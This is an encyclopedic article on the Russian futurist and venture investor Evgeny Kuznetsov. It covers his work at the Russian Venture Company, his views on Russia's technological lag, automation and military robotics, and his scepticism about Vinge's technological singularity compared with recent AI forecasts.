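# Evgeny Kuznetsov on AI, the singularity and technological change

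## From political analysis to state technology forecasting, 1970–2017

Evgeny Borisovich Kuznetsov (Russian: Евгений Борисович Кузнецов, also spelled Eugeny; born 6 August 1970) is a Russian futurist and venture investor. From 2009 to 2017 he held senior posts at the Russian Venture Company (RVC), a state-owned fund that invests in other venture funds, and he ran it for some months of 2016. He later co-founded the investment firms Orbita Capital Partners and Digital Evolution Ventures. Startup Village's *Eugeny Kuznetsov*, a speaker profile for a 2023 technology conference, lists him as an ambassador of Singularity University, a Californian education company. He now speaks publicly about automation, artificial intelligence (AI) and the future of human beings. His views are of interest because, as a manager of state innovation policy, he spent more than seven years trying to get Russian companies,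 universities and officials to prepare for new technologies. Several other people share his name, including a World Bank economist who advised Skolkovo, the technology centre outside Moscow.

Some terms recur throughout his work. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which AI smarter than humans makes change so fast that people can no longer use past experience to predict what comes next. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in 1993. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend their lives and improve their mental and physical abilities. A development institution is a Russian state body that promotes innovation, such as RVC, Skolkovo or the nanotechnology company Rosnano.

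Foresight is organised long-range forecasting, usually done with expert groups, to guide policy or investment. The Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, does a good deal of it for the Russian state. HSE (2016) lists the tasks as studying the future of particular fields, choosing priorities for the official list of critical technologies, and drawing up road maps for industries, markets and regions. A presidential decree of May 2012 gave the work official standing by providing for a National Technology Foresight System.

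Venture capital is money that investors put into young technology companies in exchange for part of the ownership, which they hope to sell later at a much higher price. Kuznetsov (2017), in *Problems of Transition to an Innovation Model of Economy*, explained that such companies rarely borrow because nobody can tell when they would repay the lender and they have no collateral to offer. Grants can work at the earliest stage but don't protect against fraudsters who pose as inventors. Venture investors spread the risk across several companies. By Kuznetsov's rule of thumb, out of ten companies in a fund, three go bankrupt, three break even, three make a small profit, and one earns enough to cover the losses on the others.

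### Early career

Kuznetsov comes from St Petersburg and graduated from its state university. The fullest biography of him accompanies his article *Отставание для нас — это скрепа* (roughly, "Lagging behind is what binds us together"; Kuznetsov, 2018). According to it, he began his career in politics, where he did political analysis and sociological research, ran campaigns in federal and regional elections, and devised his own methods for forecasting political, social and technological change.

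In 2001 and 2002 he worked at the North-West strategic research centre, where he carried out strategic studies and drew up recommendations on social and economic questions. In 2002 he moved to Imageland Edelman, an international public relations agency, where he planned campaigns for corporate clients and national political campaigns. He turned to science in 2006, when he and the sociologist Simon Kordonsky created a foundation to support science, education and medicine. In 2009 he also became head of a committee for relations with scientists at the Russian branch of the International Association of Business Communicators.

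This account of the years before RVC is based on a single biography, which contains no names of campaigns, clients or publications that a reader could check. It also contains no description of the forecasting methods and no predictions that Kuznetsov made with them.

### The Russian Venture Company

The Russian government founded RVC in 2006, when the country had hardly any early-stage investment in technology. *Q&A* (Nielsen 2013), a Moscow Times interview with RVC's general director Igor Agamirzyan, gives its capital as 30 billion roubles, then about $1 billion. RVC worked as a fund of funds. It put state money into venture funds alongside private investors, and the fund managers looked for startups. By January 2013 the funds had invested in 131 startups. Agamirzyan said the purpose was to create an independent venture capital system, so expertise and contacts mattered as well as profit.

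The company's later figures show growth and then almost none. RUSSOFT's *RVC publishes its Annual Report 2015* (2016) reports that at the end of 2015 RVC had a part in 23 funds worth 33.7 billion roubles, which had approved 191 projects. For the end of 2016, Kuznetsov gave 21 funds worth 32.3 billion, of which RVC had supplied 19.9 billion, and 194 approved companies. Medical technology and pharmaceuticals took 30 percent of the investment, information technology and the internet 28 percent, and energy 10 percent. The two sources differ on exits, the sales through which a venture fund earns its return. RUSSOFT reported 24 by the end of 2015, while Kuznetsov gave 11 at the end of 2016, possibly for that year alone.

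Kuznetsov joined RVC in 2009 as director of development and communications, and later directed strategic communications. He became a deputy general director and head of the project office in April 2014, and programme director in December 2015. The 2025 conference version of Startup Village's *Eugeny Kuznetsov* credits him with starting and guiding RVC's work on entrepreneurship, universities, technology transfer and public communication about innovation. None of these job titles is fund manager, so the investment record above is the company's and offers little evidence about Kuznetsov as an investor.

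Kuznetsov argued that a fund needed these other programmes because pumping money into startups had not been enough, as many people had expected it to be when RVC began. In his view, state money works as a simple supplement to private money only where a country already has experienced investors and few obstacles to growth. Russia had neither, and there state money could even become "toxic", because it brought inspections and official controls without helping the business much. RVC therefore turned to what Kuznetsov called "smart state money", which combined investment with three kinds of help. It trained startups, chiefly through GenerationS, a programme launched in 2013 that drew 4,200 applications in 2016. It supported universities that wanted to turn research into companies. It also worked with large corporations, which had to learn to buy new technology, since by Kuznetsov's figures corporations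 take over 98 percent of the startups that receive venture money.

The state itself was one obstacle. Kuznetsov argued that it should take more risk than private investors, who leave the market if they have to bear the riskiest stage. But while still a deputy head of the company, he complained in print that anyone in Russia who put state money into a risky venture could expect a criminal case.

### The 2011 talk at the Higher School of Economics

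Kuznetsov gave an early statement of his views on technology in the slides for a 2011 talk at HSE, *Technological and Social Challenges as a Basis for New Mindset*. He listed three technological challenges. Barriers to global cooperation were falling, people were producing intellectual property faster and faster, so that expertise quickly went out of date, and networks and personalised communication were weakening traditional identities. In his view, these changes meant that people would have to retrain constantly, flexibility would become a key priority, and the "creative class", those who supply knowledge and solutions, would gain in importance and expect more freedom.

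In the slides, Kuznetsov attributed the obsolescence of skills to how quickly people produced new knowledge. The slides do not mention AI or automation.

Half of the talk concerned Russia. Kuznetsov argued that consumption there depended on income from natural resources and had no direct link to labour or efficiency. He said the most active social groups were trying to hold on to this income rather than develop the country, and that the young and the creative class saw no future in such an arrangement. He called for a new social contract that would move Russia from a society built on fair redistribution to one built on development. He proposed, among other things, shaping young people's image of the future and creating markets free of the legacy of earlier periods. The slides contain no supporting data, and the argument is best read as a programme. But the call for new markets matched what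 the state asked RVC to work on four years later.

### The National Technology Initiative

In December 2014 President Vladimir Putin proposed the National Technology Initiative (NTI), a state programme to build companies for future technology markets. The Prime Minister made RVC the programme's project office in 2015. MISIS's *National Technology Initiative* described the goal as building fundamentally new markets and creating the conditions for Russia's global technological leadership by 2035.

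Kuznetsov argued for concentrating on new markets because he thought any attempt to modernise existing industries was bound to fail. In his view, growth now came from new industries that were displacing old ones in every sector at once. In medicine, for example, he said that China and other countries that were catching up could not reproduce the American or German system on a national scale, so they were betting on prevention, early prediction of disease and telemedicine, which might also turn out cheaper. Kuznetsov also expected the NTI to gather Russia's many uncoordinated support schemes into one pool that startups and investors could understand. He predicted that the Russian venture market would then grow exponentially.

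The planning began with foresight sessions. From 12 to 16 May 2015, RVC held the yearly "Foresight Fleet" on the Volga with the state's Agency for Strategic Initiatives and a foundation for small innovative companies. Entrepreneurs, researchers, officials and education experts worked there on road maps for the NTI. Each market had its own working group. According to Kruzhok's *The National Technology Initiative*, a technology entrepreneur, an expert in the field and a deputy minister jointly led each group, and at one point there were 12 groups, most of them working on the programme's nine markets. RVC wrote the guidelines for the road maps and gave the groups technical and expert support.

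Each finished road map went to the government for approval and funding. In October 2015 the presidium of the council for economic modernisation approved the first four: AeroNet for pilotless aircraft, AutoNet for road vehicles, MariNet for shipping and NeuroNet for neurotechnology. MISIS's *National Technological Initiative (NTI)* reported that the state had set aside up to 10 billion roubles to begin work on them in 2016. The industry ministry was to arrange funding for the three transport plans, and the education and science ministry was to do so for NeuroNet.

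Foresight of this kind is partly a forecast and partly a commitment. *What will be the markets and technologies in 10 years* (Konstantinov, 2015), a June 2015 interview with Kuznetsov about the NTI, introduces the programme by saying that the future is hard to predict but that people can create it. An obvious weakness of the method is that leading technology businesses helped to define what Russia should do in the markets where they hoped to work. Kuznetsov described the general problem in 2017, though he was not writing about the NTI. He wrote that in Russia, groups of developers who compete for official backing set the technological priorities and hardly try to start from what society needs.

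The goal of world leadership was also open to doubt from the start. In *National Technological Initiative*, Kurakova and Petrov (2015) examined the part of the programme that dealt with new production technologies, and used a country's share of patents to measure its readiness to influence high-technology markets. By that measure Russia started very low, as Kuznetsov's own figures later showed.

RVC's role as the NTI's project office is well documented, but Kuznetsov's personal contribution is harder to establish. Startup Village calls him one of the initiators and leaders of the programme's development from its early formation. Konstantinov's interview confirms that Kuznetsov spoke for the programme in public as deputy head of RVC. But RUSSOFT's summary of the annual report credits the President with proposing the programme and the Prime Minister with appointing RVC, and mentions no manager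 at the company. The claim that Kuznetsov was an initiator therefore rests on conference biographies.

### The National Report of 2015

In 2015, Kuznetsov managed the group of authors who prepared the first National Report on Innovations in Russia, according to a conference biography, Startup Village's *Eugeny Kuznetsov*. The report compared Russia with 15 leading innovative economies on 72 indicators. Its general conclusion, as given in the third edition by Andrushchak, Artemov and colleagues (2017), *Национальный доклад об инновациях в России 2017*, was that the innovation system as a whole was backward, although the country had done fairly well in education, infrastructure and state funding for research.

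The indicators form a grid, or "dashboard". Kuznetsov described a slightly larger version, with 75 indicators, in 2017. One side of the grid follows an invention from its creation through commercialisation to large-scale use. The other runs from general conditions through funding and demand to current activity and results. The grid shows at which step a country falls behind. Russia looked acceptable in the early steps, with many researchers and a large science budget, but fell behind in the later ones. Kuznetsov wrote that it trailed the 15 countries by a factor of 37 in patents, 7 in startups, 8 in venture investment, and 5 in exports of innovative products as a share of the economy.

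The state took up some of the advice. For the 2017 edition, Andrushchak and colleagues asked 33 people from government, development institutions, companies and the expert community what had become of the 2015 and 2016 recommendations. Depending on the recommendation, 3 to 23 percent thought the state had carried it out, and 37 to 97 percent saw at least some attention to it. Officials had moved furthest on support for large and medium-sized innovative companies and for priority technologies. They had neglected the proposals for managing the system as a whole, such as regular monitoring with the dashboard and a clearer division of labour between RVC and the other development institutions, whose work overlapped.

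By 2017 Russia's gap with the leading countries was narrowing on 22 of 62 indicators of general conditions and on 7 of 15 indicators of resources. Russia remained critically behind in every category of results, such as publications, patents and innovative products. These numbers are hard to compare with those of 2015 because the new authors, who did not include Kuznetsov, had raised the number of indicators to 108 and kept survey questions only where they could find no statistics.

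### Acting head of RVC and departure

In 2016 Kuznetsov took over from Agamirzyan as acting head of RVC, but sources disagree about the dates. One Startup Village profile has him as acting chief executive from April 2016, and the version for the 2025 conference omits the post. The biography printed with his 2018 article gives July to December 2016. The July start is better supported, because HSE, where Agamirzyan became a vice president after leaving RVC, dated his leadership of RVC from April 2009 to June 2016. The December end date is also fairly secure. *Three quarters of Russian venture capital* (2016), a press release from the Russian venture capital association, RAVI, still referred to Kuznetsov as acting general director in December, and in his article of early 2017 he was a deputy again.

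The same release shows how small the industry was after a decade of state effort. In the first nine months of 2016, venture investors made 145 deals in Russia, worth $105 million. About three quarters of both the deals and the money went to information and communications technology, and funds with state participation made more than half of the investments outside that sector. Twelve of the 13 new funds were private, a clear change from the previous two years. Kuznetsov said the market inspired "moderate optimism". He had reason to be careful, because by his own account Russia had ranked second in Europe for venture funds and investment at the start of 2013 and had slowed down since.

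Kuznetsov announced that he was leaving RVC in March 2017. Within a year he was arguing in public that large Russian companies had held back the innovation economy that the development institutions were supposed to build.

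## Automation, work and Russia's technological lag, 2017–2025

After leaving RVC, Kuznetsov became an investor and public speaker. By March 2018 he was Singularity University's ambassador in Russia. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded the university in 2008 to teach managers about fast-changing technologies. Startup Village still called Kuznetsov its ambassador in 2025, but Startup Village's current profile of him does not. By June 2018 he was also general director of his investment firm, Orbita Capital Partners.

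### A venture fund for Rosatom

Kuznetsov's new work was only partly private, because Orbita manages Digital Evolution Ventures, a fund that Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, set up in mid-2018. Startup Village calls him the fund's co-founder and chief executive, while Rosatom describes the fund as its own and says Orbita chooses the projects and sets the investment terms.

Rosatom set up the fund after President Putin told it and four other state corporations in 2017 to finance small innovative companies. EWDN's *Rosatom to launch $100 million venture fund* reported that Rosatom would put in 6 billion roubles, but the final commitment was up to 3 billion, about $47 million at the time. Rosatom's *Financing innovations* (2018) explained that the corporation had chosen an investment partnership to attract other investors, who might double or triple the total. By January 2021 Rosatom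 had paid in its 3 billion and expected another investor to match that amount.

The fund looked for companies outside the nuclear business, in fields such as AI for industry, renewable energy, 3D printing, new materials and smart cities. Kuznetsov told the state news agency TASS in June 2018 that it was already considering more than 20 companies. He told EWDN that the fund could invest abroad as well as in Russia (*Rosatom launches new venture fund*). Orbita's contract runs for ten years, five for investing and five for managing the companies and selling the stakes.

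Rosatom's *Images for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counted 13 investments halfway through the first period. One was AlphaOpen, whose software runs the engineering systems of buildings. It received 130 million roubles from the fund and a state-backed partner. Another was Titan Power Solution, which makes energy storage systems that Rosatom could use in wind turbines. It received a combined 60 million roubles from three funds.

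The investment closest to Kuznetsov's interest in AI was Botkin.AI, a program that looks for signs of disease in medical images. Before investing, the fund required a test. The developers received 1,500 chest scans in one Russian region, including 50 from patients known to have cancer, and the program found signs of cancer in 66. Doctors re-examined 16 patients and found tumours that their colleagues had missed. If these patients account for the 16 flagged scans beyond the 50 known cases, the program raised no false alarms, which would be remarkable for any screening method. The figures come from the investor's newsletter, so they are better evidence of why the fund invested in the program than of its accuracy.

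### Why Russia lags

Kuznetsov gave his fullest explanation of Russian backwardness in the March 2018 interview. He began with what he called practices, or ways of organising a society. He said that populations grow, people live longer, and countries compete to build a large civilisation and run it well. In his view, a new machine matters less than the form of management that comes with it. Japan's lean production, for example, changed companies worldwide. He saw America and China as the leaders at the time, America with its management of the digital economy and China with its mixture of central control and a developed market.

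Kuznetsov thought Russia had produced leading practices only once, in the late empire and the mature Soviet Union. Soviet planners applied the industrial idea of the assembly line to the state. He called the result crude and, before the Second World War, mostly counterproductive, but said the planned economy had proved itself between 1945 and 1965. In every other period Russia fell far behind and then caught up in a rush. He called the lag a *skrepa*, a clamp that holds society together, because the elite does not want to give up practices that its own social ties depend on.

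He argued that this resistance now rests on resource rent, the income from oil, gas and other raw materials. In 1998 and 1999 the idea took hold in Russian politics that the country mainly needed to distribute this income fairly. That worked for some years. People close to power fought over property while private business filled the remaining niches and grew. From 2004 the state put much of the rent into reserve funds, and consumption kept rising but investment grew slowly. In his view, the financial crisis of 2007–2009 should have been a warning, but the state used its money to protect the comfort of the elite. By 2018 the rent could no longer satisfy both the elite and the population. Kuznetsov warned that upheavals come when people start to live worse after a period of relative comfort, rather than when they have always been poor.

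The development institutions came in the middle of this cycle. Kuznetsov compared RVC, Skolkovo and Rosnano to the "regiments of the new order", the European-style units that the tsars raised in the 17th century alongside their old army. He thought the country had needed a much wider change, with free enterprise and as much decentralisation as possible. This was partly because he expected thousands of small computers inside machine parts to coordinate with one another in the factory of the future, without a central supercomputer, and he thought such an economy needed a similar form of government. Large Russian companies saw that such an economy threatened their business and raised barriers. Entrepreneurs who could not compete with them for big contracts began to leave the country.

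His main evidence was the corporate venture fund, through which a large company invests in startups. In 2011 the presidential administration told the big state companies to create such funds, and nearly all of them formally refused. Kuznetsov said American companies had lost money on theirs for ten years but accepted the losses because they were learning new rules. He described a second Russian attempt in 2017 as more successful but patchy. Digital Evolution Ventures came out of that attempt, so he soon earned his living from the remedy he recommended. He also exaggerated the contrast between the two countries by saying that every large American company had a corporate venture fund, and he gave no figures for Russia.

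The one advantage of lagging, in Kuznetsov's account, is that countries can copy what others have developed after those others have made and corrected the expensive mistakes. In the 1950s the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made a similar argument about European industrialisation. Kuznetsov said that where the world took a century to modernise, Russia slept for 70 years, fought for 20 and caught up in 10. The drawback was that it entered each new era without the social skills to manage it, as when its industrialisation ended in revolution.

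He doubted that Russia could repeat this, because it had no intellectual school working on a Russian model of technological breakthrough and no elite willing to accept a lower standard of living for the good of society. He therefore called for an "ethical initiative" more than a technological one, an obvious reference to the NTI. He knew that economists dispute whether Protestantism produced capitalism, but he compared the ethical initiative to the Reformation because of the fierce public argument that had weakened old institutions and let new ones replace them.

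Kuznetsov's diagnosis explains why money alone did not create an innovation economy, an attempt he had watched from inside. It is less clear how the changes he proposed would begin. He wanted decentralisation and open debate, but he thought the only mechanism that had ever worked in Russia was mobilisation, which the state directs from the centre. He himself asked how modernisation could happen in any other way, and did not resolve the question.

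### Jobs and robots

Kuznetsov argued that Russia had already been through the worst of the job losses that other countries still faced. A robotised economy needs fewer workers, and he expected the rest of the world to find the change "incredibly hard". Russia had lost jobs on a large scale about 20 years earlier, and people had found other work by themselves. By 2018 it had too few workers, so it could have automated quickly without putting people out of work, "if anyone had been seriously working on it". He added that Russia would be in a completely different position if the state had spent its money in 2010 on robots rather than on the elite.

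Other Russian researchers were more worried at the time. The Moscow Times' *Automation May Push 20M Russians Into Unemployment, Study Says* (2019) reported a study by the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, which estimated that 20.1 million Russians risked losing their jobs to automation by 2030. One of the researchers, Stepan Zemtsov, warned that some people would be unable to retrain and compete with robots. The newspaper later corrected the article to say that the projection assumed employers would introduce all the technology at once. The figure therefore measures how many jobs machines could do and does not predict unemployment.

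Kuznetsov has been right about the shortage of workers. Russia's official unemployment rate was a little over 2 percent in 2025. In the Gaidar Institute's *Robots are filling empty positions rather than replacing people amid labor shortage*, the economist Margarita Kropocheva argued that fears of unemployment from automation are less pressing in Russia than elsewhere, because robots there take vacant jobs.

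Fast automation did not follow. www1.ru's *Russian Robot Painted in Gzhel* (2025), a news report on a speech by the businessman Konstantin Malofeev, reported that Russia had 29 industrial robots per 10,000 workers and was among the laggards. The International Federation of Robotics put the world average for 2023 at 162. The Russian figure comes from a weak source, but even double that figure would be far below the world average.

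Price is part of the reason Russia has few robots. According to the Gaidar Institute's *Stepan Zemtsov Spoke at the Round Table Discussion*, machines could do about 44 percent of Russian jobs, but migrant labour was still cheaper than robots, and the country had too few entrepreneurs to bring in new technology. A shortage of workers encourages automation only if it makes labour expensive compared with machines. Kuznetsov's claim was conditional, so the low number of robots does not refute it, but he named political will as the missing condition and did not mention wages.

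The comparison to the 1990s is also flawed. Russians lost their jobs then because the economy collapsed, and the factories that closed did not reopen as automated plants. The experience may have taught people to look after themselves, but it did not leave Russia with the engineers, suppliers and investment that automation requires.

The other half of the argument, that foreign countries would struggle with displaced workers, is more doubtful. The economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov, whose paper HSE's *Technological Unemployment* summarises, pointed out that the many past predictions of mass unemployment from machines were all wrong. Automation replaced between 360,000 and 670,000 American workers from 1990 to 2007, a small number for an economy of that size. According to Kulikova's *ВЭФ спрогнозировал исчезновение 128 млн рабочих мест к 2032 году*, the World Economic Forum expected in December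 2026 that 128 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2032 and 217 million new ones would appear, a net gain of 89 million.

Neither source settles the matter. Kapeliushnikov's American figures cover a period before AI could do office work, and a net gain in jobs does little for people who cannot do the new ones. According to the same forecast, 64 percent of employees will need new skills. Kuznetsov spoke of a difficult adaptation rather than permanent mass unemployment, and this weaker claim could still be true.

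### Problems that no great power had solved

Kuznetsov said that China, the United States and Europe all lacked effective answers to four problems: displaced workers, the destruction of privacy on the internet, the manipulation of democracy through social networks and fake news, and climate change, which might force hundreds of millions of people to move. He therefore thought Russia still had a theoretical chance to mobilise and pull ahead.

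He was right that these problems were unsolved, and they still are. The European Union's data protection law took effect two months after the interview and gave people new rights over their data, but it did not end large-scale data collection. His conclusion about Russia is much weaker. A country gains from a problem its rivals have not solved only if it has a better solution, and Kuznetsov proposed one only for the first problem. On privacy, manipulation and climate, he named no Russian practice that other countries might want to copy.

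### Robot armies

Kuznetsov was an optimist in 2018 because of the prospect of military danger, by his own account. He regarded nuclear missiles as weapons of a past technological era and "fully robotised autonomous" weapons as those of the present one. He predicted that in the coming years the whole world would adopt programmes to robotise its armies faster. Russia had a good army by the standards of the 1990s but could not meet this challenge. He said it could build a prototype for a test range but was physically unable to build a million robots, because that would take robotised factories and a domestic supply of electronics also made by robots.

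The major military powers have moved in the direction Kuznetsov forecast, though his phrase "the whole world" was too broad and people still make up the bulk of every large army. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia did the same in late 2025. At the end of 2025 the US Department of Defense announced a programme of about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones.

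Whether Kuznetsov's forecast about a million robots was right depends on what counts as a robot. In April 2025 Putin said that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones in the previous year. If every drone is a robot, Kuznetsov was wrong within seven years. But human pilots steer most of these drones by radio or fibre-optic cable, so they are not fully autonomous. Some can follow a target by themselves at the end of the flight, which makes them partly autonomous at most.

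Official Russian policy also stops short of full autonomy. The technology expert Vadim Medvedev wrote in the newspaper Izvestia in October 2026 that Putin, in a recent speech, had left the final decision in security uses of AI to a human. By Kuznetsov's own definition, then, Russia has not been shown to have built a million robots, and the forecast has not been disproved.

That reading is generous, because Kuznetsov was talking about industrial capacity, and he underestimated Russia's. Russian industry learned to produce flying weapons in the millions without the robotised factories he considered necessary. He was closer to the truth about electronics, since the manufacturers still depend heavily on Chinese parts.

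Kuznetsov also expected the military gap to get the attention of an elite that had ignored complaints from entrepreneurs. He thought leaders would notice an army that could not fight, and would discover that appointing nephews to state posts does not produce a new army. He allowed about ten years for this, until 2028. He compared the moment to the reforms of Peter the Great and said that Russia's main enemy was its lazy elite, which military shocks had always helped to replace. The war in Ukraine has been such a shock, and the growth of drone production shows that the state can still mobilise an industry, but not that a different kind of elite has come to power.

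### The rent model and the criticisms of 2020

Kuznetsov's forecast with the shortest deadline concerned resource rent. In March 2018 he predicted that in about two years Russia would admit that "the old horse has died" and that it needed a new one. He expected the main cause to be shock at realising how far behind the country was. He described the process using the five stages of grief and placed Russia in the second, anger.

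The admission did not come by 2020. Kuznetsov did not say who would have to make it, so the forecast is hard to judge exactly, but in his next long interview, in November 2020, he described a country moving the other way. He said that growth had slowed sharply since 2015, that the state was taking over more and more of the economy, and that pessimism was spreading among entrepreneurs. He compared the result to South Korea 20 or 30 years earlier, when a few conglomerates controlled the market and small firms could only hope to become their suppliers.

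Kuznetsov thought money was no longer the main shortage. State money came with too much bureaucracy, and private investors wanted to run the companies themselves. The typical Russian investor, he said, collects businesses for himself or his children. Successful founders were moving abroad instead of starting a second and third company and training others, as founders in other countries do.

Kuznetsov said the state trailed the world agenda by about five years, because by the time officials had designed a programme and begun to fund it, a new trend had appeared elsewhere. He thought it was worse that no body existed to work out principles for innovation policy 20 years ahead. Without this "captain's bridge", he argued, the state changed its instruments every two or three years and had never kept to one approach for even ten. He also said that hundreds of support schemes had piled up and that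 hardly anyone understood them.

These remarks reflect badly on the NTI, although Kuznetsov did not say so. The programme had set its goals 20 years ahead, for 2035, and he had hoped that it would bring the scattered support schemes together, but five years later he was describing the same disorder. He did not explain how he had estimated the five-year lag, but his complaint about changing instruments carries some weight because he had helped to run them.

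Kuznetsov did credit the NTI with one success: its working groups had learned to change regulations in drones, cell biotechnology and solar power, where owners of panels had gained the right to feed surplus electricity into the grid. This was more modest than world leadership in new markets, but it fitted his changed view of what development institutions should do. For years he had argued that if Russia could not improve its whole business climate, it could at least build "greenhouses" for startups. Skolkovo had shown him that such protection does not help a company that cannot reach customers. He now wanted the institutions to open markets, for instance by helping startups win large orders from the state and corporations, as he said the Chinese did. He was unsure whether this should come before the fight against corrupt tenders.

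Fear of inspectors remained an obstacle. Kuznetsov said that in other countries, an entrepreneur who takes an early-stage state grant, honestly tries and fails owes nothing. In Russia, only one state fund, the Bortnik Fund, gave grants on those terms. The others expected their money back, and managers made each decision thinking about what they would tell the state auditors.

In the same interview, Kuznetsov discussed education through the example of Samsung, retelling a story he and others had heard from its senior managers. About 15 years earlier, the company's president had returned from the United States and declared that Samsung would compete by being better rather than cheaper. Asked how, he said he did not know. He banned neckties, made all engineers and managers study the humanities, and asked them to report each year on what had changed. The company built its large technology centre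 and hired engineers from India, China and Russia only after several years of this. Kuznetsov thought Russian companies were changing in similar ways, but very slowly.

In 2011 he had wanted people to retrain constantly because knowledge went out of date. The Samsung employees in his story already had the technical skills, but he said they needed a broader culture before they could design products that competed with Apple's. The story is a company's flattering account of itself, and it does not separate the effect of the humanities courses from that of the new centre and the foreign engineers. It does match his 2018 argument that practices have to change before technology can do much good. By November 2026 he was describing the reverse order, in which a new technology first breaks up the old social structure and people then slowly build new institutions around it.

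## The singularity, AI risk and the status of AI

Kuznetsov described that order of events on 28 November 2026 in an interview with Vokrug Sveta ("Around the World"), a Russian popular magazine. The interviewer began by asking whether Vinge's idea of a singularity was still relevant, and Kuznetsov said he was sceptical about lightning-fast change. The subject does not come up in his 2018 and 2020 interviews, which covered robots, the economy and the state but not machines with goals of their own.

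### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To keep the forecast from always being thirty years away, he added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Scientists might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might connect so closely to computers that they became superhuman themselves, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended largely on computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement.

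His main argument is that progress speeds up once a being more intelligent than humans drives it. Such a being can invent a still more intelligent one, which takes less time to invent the next. The mathematician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

Vinge compared the change with the rise of humankind. Animals often adapt to problems only as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such simulations much faster still would take the world as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He suggested that a post-human era might begin within a month or two of the breakthrough, or even a day or two.

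Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, or the critics who thought machines could never have minds might be right. Hardware would then stop improving, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Vinge expected this to leave only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". It might seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, without the superhuman intelligence that he considered the essence of the singularity.

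### Kuznetsov's reply

Kuznetsov accepted that technological breakthroughs can be fast but said that society reorganises more slowly. In his view, the technologies of food, manufacturing, transport, communication and energy are changing, and a new global political and economic model is forming based on them. He thought a new order of production and government would take another 10–15 years to develop from these changes, which puts it between late 2036 and late 2041.

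Kuznetsov gave the wheel, farming and the internet as precedents, and said that each had changed society deeply without changing human nature. He expected the coming changes to be sharp but to follow the same order, with a break-up first and a slow rebuilding afterwards.

Kuznetsov disagreed with Vinge about both the speed of change and whether it can be predicted. If people can still use the pattern of past revolutions to predict what will happen, there is no singularity in Vinge's sense, however fast the technology moves. Kuznetsov's future is closer to the one Vinge expected without superhuman intelligence, in which people have plenty of new technology and struggle to absorb it, though Kuznetsov thinks they will eventually succeed. He did not say in this answer whether or when he expects AI to surpass humans, although that was the premise of the question.

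Kuznetsov also did not explain how he arrived at 10–15 years, and his precedents suggest a longer period. Farming took thousands of years to spread across Europe. The World Wide Web opened to the public in the early 1990s, and the European Union's main data protection law took effect only in 2018. The closest parallel in his earlier statements is a 2018 remark that corporate venture funds had begun to change the companies that owned them only in the funds' tenth or even fifteenth year. He did not connect the two figures, and a world order presumably takes longer to change than a company.

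### How his dates compare with AI forecasts

Several AI forecasters gave much earlier dates in the same month. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed its development. Its forecasters gave a 35–65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg (November 2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally estimating it at 65 percent. By minimal AGI, Legg means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can.

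The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

These forecasters disagree, but Kuznetsov could be right no matter which of them is right, because they predicted when AI would gain certain abilities and he predicted when institutions would change. A machine might outperform every scientist in 2027, while courts, schools and tax systems might take until 2040 to adjust.

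The practical implications of Kuznetsov's forecast depend heavily on which of the other forecasts is correct. If Erdil's median is correct, the new institutions would take shape at about the same time as full automation, and people would have the whole period to experiment with weaker systems. If the AI Futures Project is correct, machines would do the best research for nine to fourteen years with no settled order to govern them. Kuznetsov cited the slowness of society as a reason to doubt Vinge, but it is also a reason to worry if the breakthrough comes fast.

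Drawing on his own experience, Kuznetsov estimated in 2020 that the Russian state ran about five years behind the world agenda. If it still does, it is only now responding to AI as it was in 2021, which adds to the worry.

### Does the analogy with past inventions hold?

The precedents support Kuznetsov's claim that societies adopt new technology slowly, but they do not answer Vinge's main point. People invented the wheel, farming and the internet, and each later invention still had to come from human minds that worked no faster than before, so society had time to adjust. If machines do the inventing, a second shock may arrive before people have dealt with the first.

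Growth economists have worked out how large this difference could be. *Искусственный интеллект и проблема сингулярности в экономике* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Singularity in Economics"; Kapeliushnikov, 2025) reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth. Economists use "singularity" for growth that keeps accelerating, and in practice they usually mean 20–30 percent a year, compared with the 2–3 percent that the leading economies have averaged for about 150 years. No country has grown by 30 percent a year over a long period, not even Britain in the Industrial Revolution or China in recent decades.

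An economy growing at 2–3 percent a year expands by between a fifth and a little over a half in 10–15 years. At 30 percent, it becomes about 14 times larger in ten years and about 51 times larger in fifteen. Kapeliushnikov explained that a tenfold acceleration would fit a century of technical progress into a decade. Electrification, which took the developed countries about 70 years, would take seven. In the 10–15 years Kuznetsov allows for a new order to form, people would therefore live through what used to be 100 to 150 years of change, and they might finish building institutions for a technology after it had stopped mattering.

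Whether growth accelerates like this depends on what AI can take over. Kapeliushnikov used a scheme by the economist William Nordhaus, in which machines first process data, then control other machines, and finally invent new ways of producing things. Vinge's argument is about the last stage. In 2025 Kapeliushnikov thought AI had only just begun this stage, and repeated Nordhaus's 2021 remark that it had not made a single scientific discovery. That remark is out of date, because in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

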